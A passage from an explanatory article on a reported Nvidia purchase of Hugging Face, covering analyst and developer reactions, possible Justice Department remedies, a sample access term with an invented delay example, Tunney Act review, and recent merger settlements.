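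Nvidia might also remove models that the law allows. It needs Washington's permission to sell its advanced chips in China, and its board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government before reinstating Huang. Nvidia could therefore remove a controversial Chinese model to avoid a dispute with the government. Removing it would also give Nvidia's own Nemotron models one fewer competitor on the Hub, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Nvidia had acted out of caution or self-interest. But Nvidia has far more influence in Washington than an independent Hugging Face would, and has so far used it to argue for open models.

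A better promise would let Hugging Face remove a model only under a legal order or a published rule, require it to state the reason on the model's page, and apply the same rules to Nvidia's models.

### How outsiders reacted

Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told CIO Dive that he expects Hugging Face to remain a leading community for AI models without pushing Nvidia's products. He said Nvidia "already dominates AI compute regardless of who owns Hugging Face". Futurum's data show that just under 30% of large companies get models through a hub or marketplace, while most go straight to a cloud company or model maker. That suggests many corporate buyers could ignore a biased Hub, although the figure doesn't separate Hugging Face from other hubs or open models from closed ones. But Patience saw a risk that customers would lose negotiating power over time.

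Morningstar thinks model makers are unlikely to leave Hugging Face just because a large company owns it, but considers the risk plausible if Nvidia favors itself. Vivek Arya, who covers chipmakers for Bank of America, was enthusiastic about the purchase because it would give Nvidia "control of the town square", which is close to what worries officials, w.media's *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face* reports. He also expected Nvidia to learn from the Hub where AI is heading, which could influence its chip designs.

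Developers had more personal concerns. Hartford told Fortune that he would be rich if he had a dollar for every download of Dolphin. The Italian software company noze gets the weights of almost every model it writes about from the Hub. It observes in *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* that Nvidia's position as the largest contributor "cuts both ways", because Nvidia was already a major supplier of the site's content.

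Recent criticism of Nvidia in Congress includes Warren and Blumenthal's letter about the Groq deal and a complaint by Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator from North Dakota, that Huang gives too little weight to the security risks of doing business with China. Neither was about Hugging Face, and President Trump was not commenting on the purchase when he publicly welcomed Huang's return.

### Four ways the review could end

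| Outcome | What Nvidia would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Nothing beyond its public promises | Rivals could not enforce those promises |
| Behavioural remedy | Follow binding rules on access and data, usually under a monitor | Somebody has to supervise Nvidia for years |
| Structural remedy | Give up part of Hugging Face | The most valuable parts are hard to separate |
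| Suit to block | Defend the purchase in court or abandon it | If the department loses, it may get no conditions at all |

A behavioural remedy is a binding promise about future conduct. Here it would probably require Nvidia to give other chipmakers equal access to the Hub and its libraries, set up a firewall that keeps its staff away from rivals' confidential information, and accept a monitor, an independent expert who checks compliance and reports to the department.

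The department used such terms in 2011, when it let Google buy ITA Software, whose program airlines and travel sites used to search for flights. Google had to keep licensing the program to competing sites for five years, build a firewall around their data and keep spending on research at about the level ITA had. A similar spending rule would stop Nvidia from cutting the team that works on AMD's chips and calling it a budget decision. But a time limit could leave users unprotected once it ends. About eighteen months after the restrictions on Google expired, it closed the version of the service that small developers used.

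Ticketmaster is a less encouraging example. In 2010 the department let it merge with the concert promoter Live Nation on condition that the merged company not punish venues for using competing ticket sellers. In 2019 the department said that Live Nation had repeatedly broken this condition, and had a court extend and tighten the settlement. In 2024 it sued to break up the company. A venue that lost concerts after changing ticket sellers could rarely prove why, and AMD would have the same trouble proving why a fix came late.

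A structural remedy changes who owns what, so it needs less supervision. The usual one is to sell the business that causes the problem, which here would be Hugging Face itself. A narrower option would be to give Transformers to an independent foundation, as Meta did with PyTorch in 2022. AMD, Google and Nvidia could then decide together which fixes to accept. But the foundation would need its own engineers and money, and Nvidia would keep the Hub's search, routing and private data.

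### Drafting one access term

Consider this term, written for illustration:

*For seven years after the purchase, Hugging Face will make popular new models work on other companies' accelerators as quickly as on Nvidia's, if those companies supply the necessary code and test machines.*

Nvidia could get around the promise in several ways. It could tell its own engineers about a new model weeks before release and tell AMD only on release day. AMD would then start late, even if Hugging Face reviewed its code promptly. Hugging Face could also accept code that works but runs at half speed, or move its best engineers to a new library with a different name and neglect Transformers.

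Better definitions would close some of these gaps. The time limit should start when the laboratory releases the model, whoever learned of it first. "Work" should mean that the model passes the standard tests and runs at least 90% as fast as it does with the chipmaker's own code. The promise should cover any library that does the same job as Transformers.

The choice of average also matters. In the earlier example, where nine reviews took two days each and an important one took 40, the median is two days and the ordinary average is 5.8. If the important model accounts for 91% of downloads and each of the others for 1%, the average weighted by downloads is 36.6 days, which is much closer to what AMD's customers would experience.

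Even a long delay may have an innocent cause, such as a new AMD chip that is harder to support. A monitor could check this against vLLM, the open program for serving models, which Nvidia doesn't own. In this invented example, the figures show how much longer AMD waits than Nvidia for a new model to work:

| Software | Year before the purchase | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 5 days | 12 days | 7 days longer |
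| vLLM | 6 days | 9 days | 3 days longer |

The vLLM figures suggest that AMD's new chips account for about three of the seven extra days, leaving four unexplained. The unexplained delay could be longer, because vLLM uses parts of Transformers and a delay in Transformers can slow vLLM too. It could also be due to chance if only a few important models were released that year. The monitor would then have to read the engineers' messages and staffing plans, which AMD could not do itself.

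### Court approval under the Tunney Act

If the department sues and settles, a federal judge must approve the terms under the Tunney Act of 1974. The department can file the proposed settlement with its complaint or later in the case. It also publishes a statement explaining what harm it expects from the merger, how the terms would help and which alternatives it considered. Anyone, including AMD, cloud companies and developers abroad, then has 60 days to comment, and the department must publish a response.

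The companies must disclose their contacts with government officials about the settlement, except those their trial lawyers made alone. The judge then decides whether the settlement is "in the public interest", considering its likely effect on competition, how long it lasts, whether its terms are clear and how the department would enforce them. The judge could reject a vague promise of openness on these grounds.

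The judge can't rewrite the settlement, however, and appeals courts have told judges not to reject one merely because they would have preferred other terms. The companies can also usually close the deal while the judge is still reviewing the settlement. If the judge then rejected it, the department's lawsuit would resume, but Nvidia's and Hugging Face's engineers might already have been working together for a year.

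The act doesn't apply if the department lets the waiting period end. Nvidia could therefore offer AMD a private contract, as Microsoft did with its gaming competitors, and the department could end its inquiry without a judge reading the terms.

### The department's settlements in 2025 and 2026

Under President Biden, the department rarely settled merger cases. It began settling them again in 2025, mostly with structural remedies. UnitedHealth, for example, agreed to sell 164 home-health and hospice locations so that it could buy a competitor, Amedisys.

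The most disputed settlement let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper Networks, another maker of networking equipment. The department sued to stop the purchase in January 2025 and settled in June, shortly before the trial. Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to sell a small product line and license some of Juniper's software, and it closed the purchase within a week. In July the department dismissed two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, later accused lobbyists and senior officials of overriding the antitrust staff. The department said it had settled on the merits. Several state attorneys general asked to take part in the Tunney Act review, and in November the judge let them.

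The head of the antitrust division, Gail Slater, left in February 2026. The next month, the department settled its case against Live Nation during the trial, on terms that included promises about the company's conduct. It accepted them even though Live Nation had already broken such promises once, so it evidently hasn't ruled out similar promises from Nvidia.

These cases suggest that the department would now rather settle than go to trial, though a handful of settlements under changing leaders is weak evidence of how it will handle the next case. A settlement also wouldn't bind the states, many of which refused the department's deal with Live Nation after suing alongside it and continued with the trial. New York, where Hugging Face is based, and California, where Nvidia is based, could also challenge this purchase under the Clayton Act, whatever the department decides.
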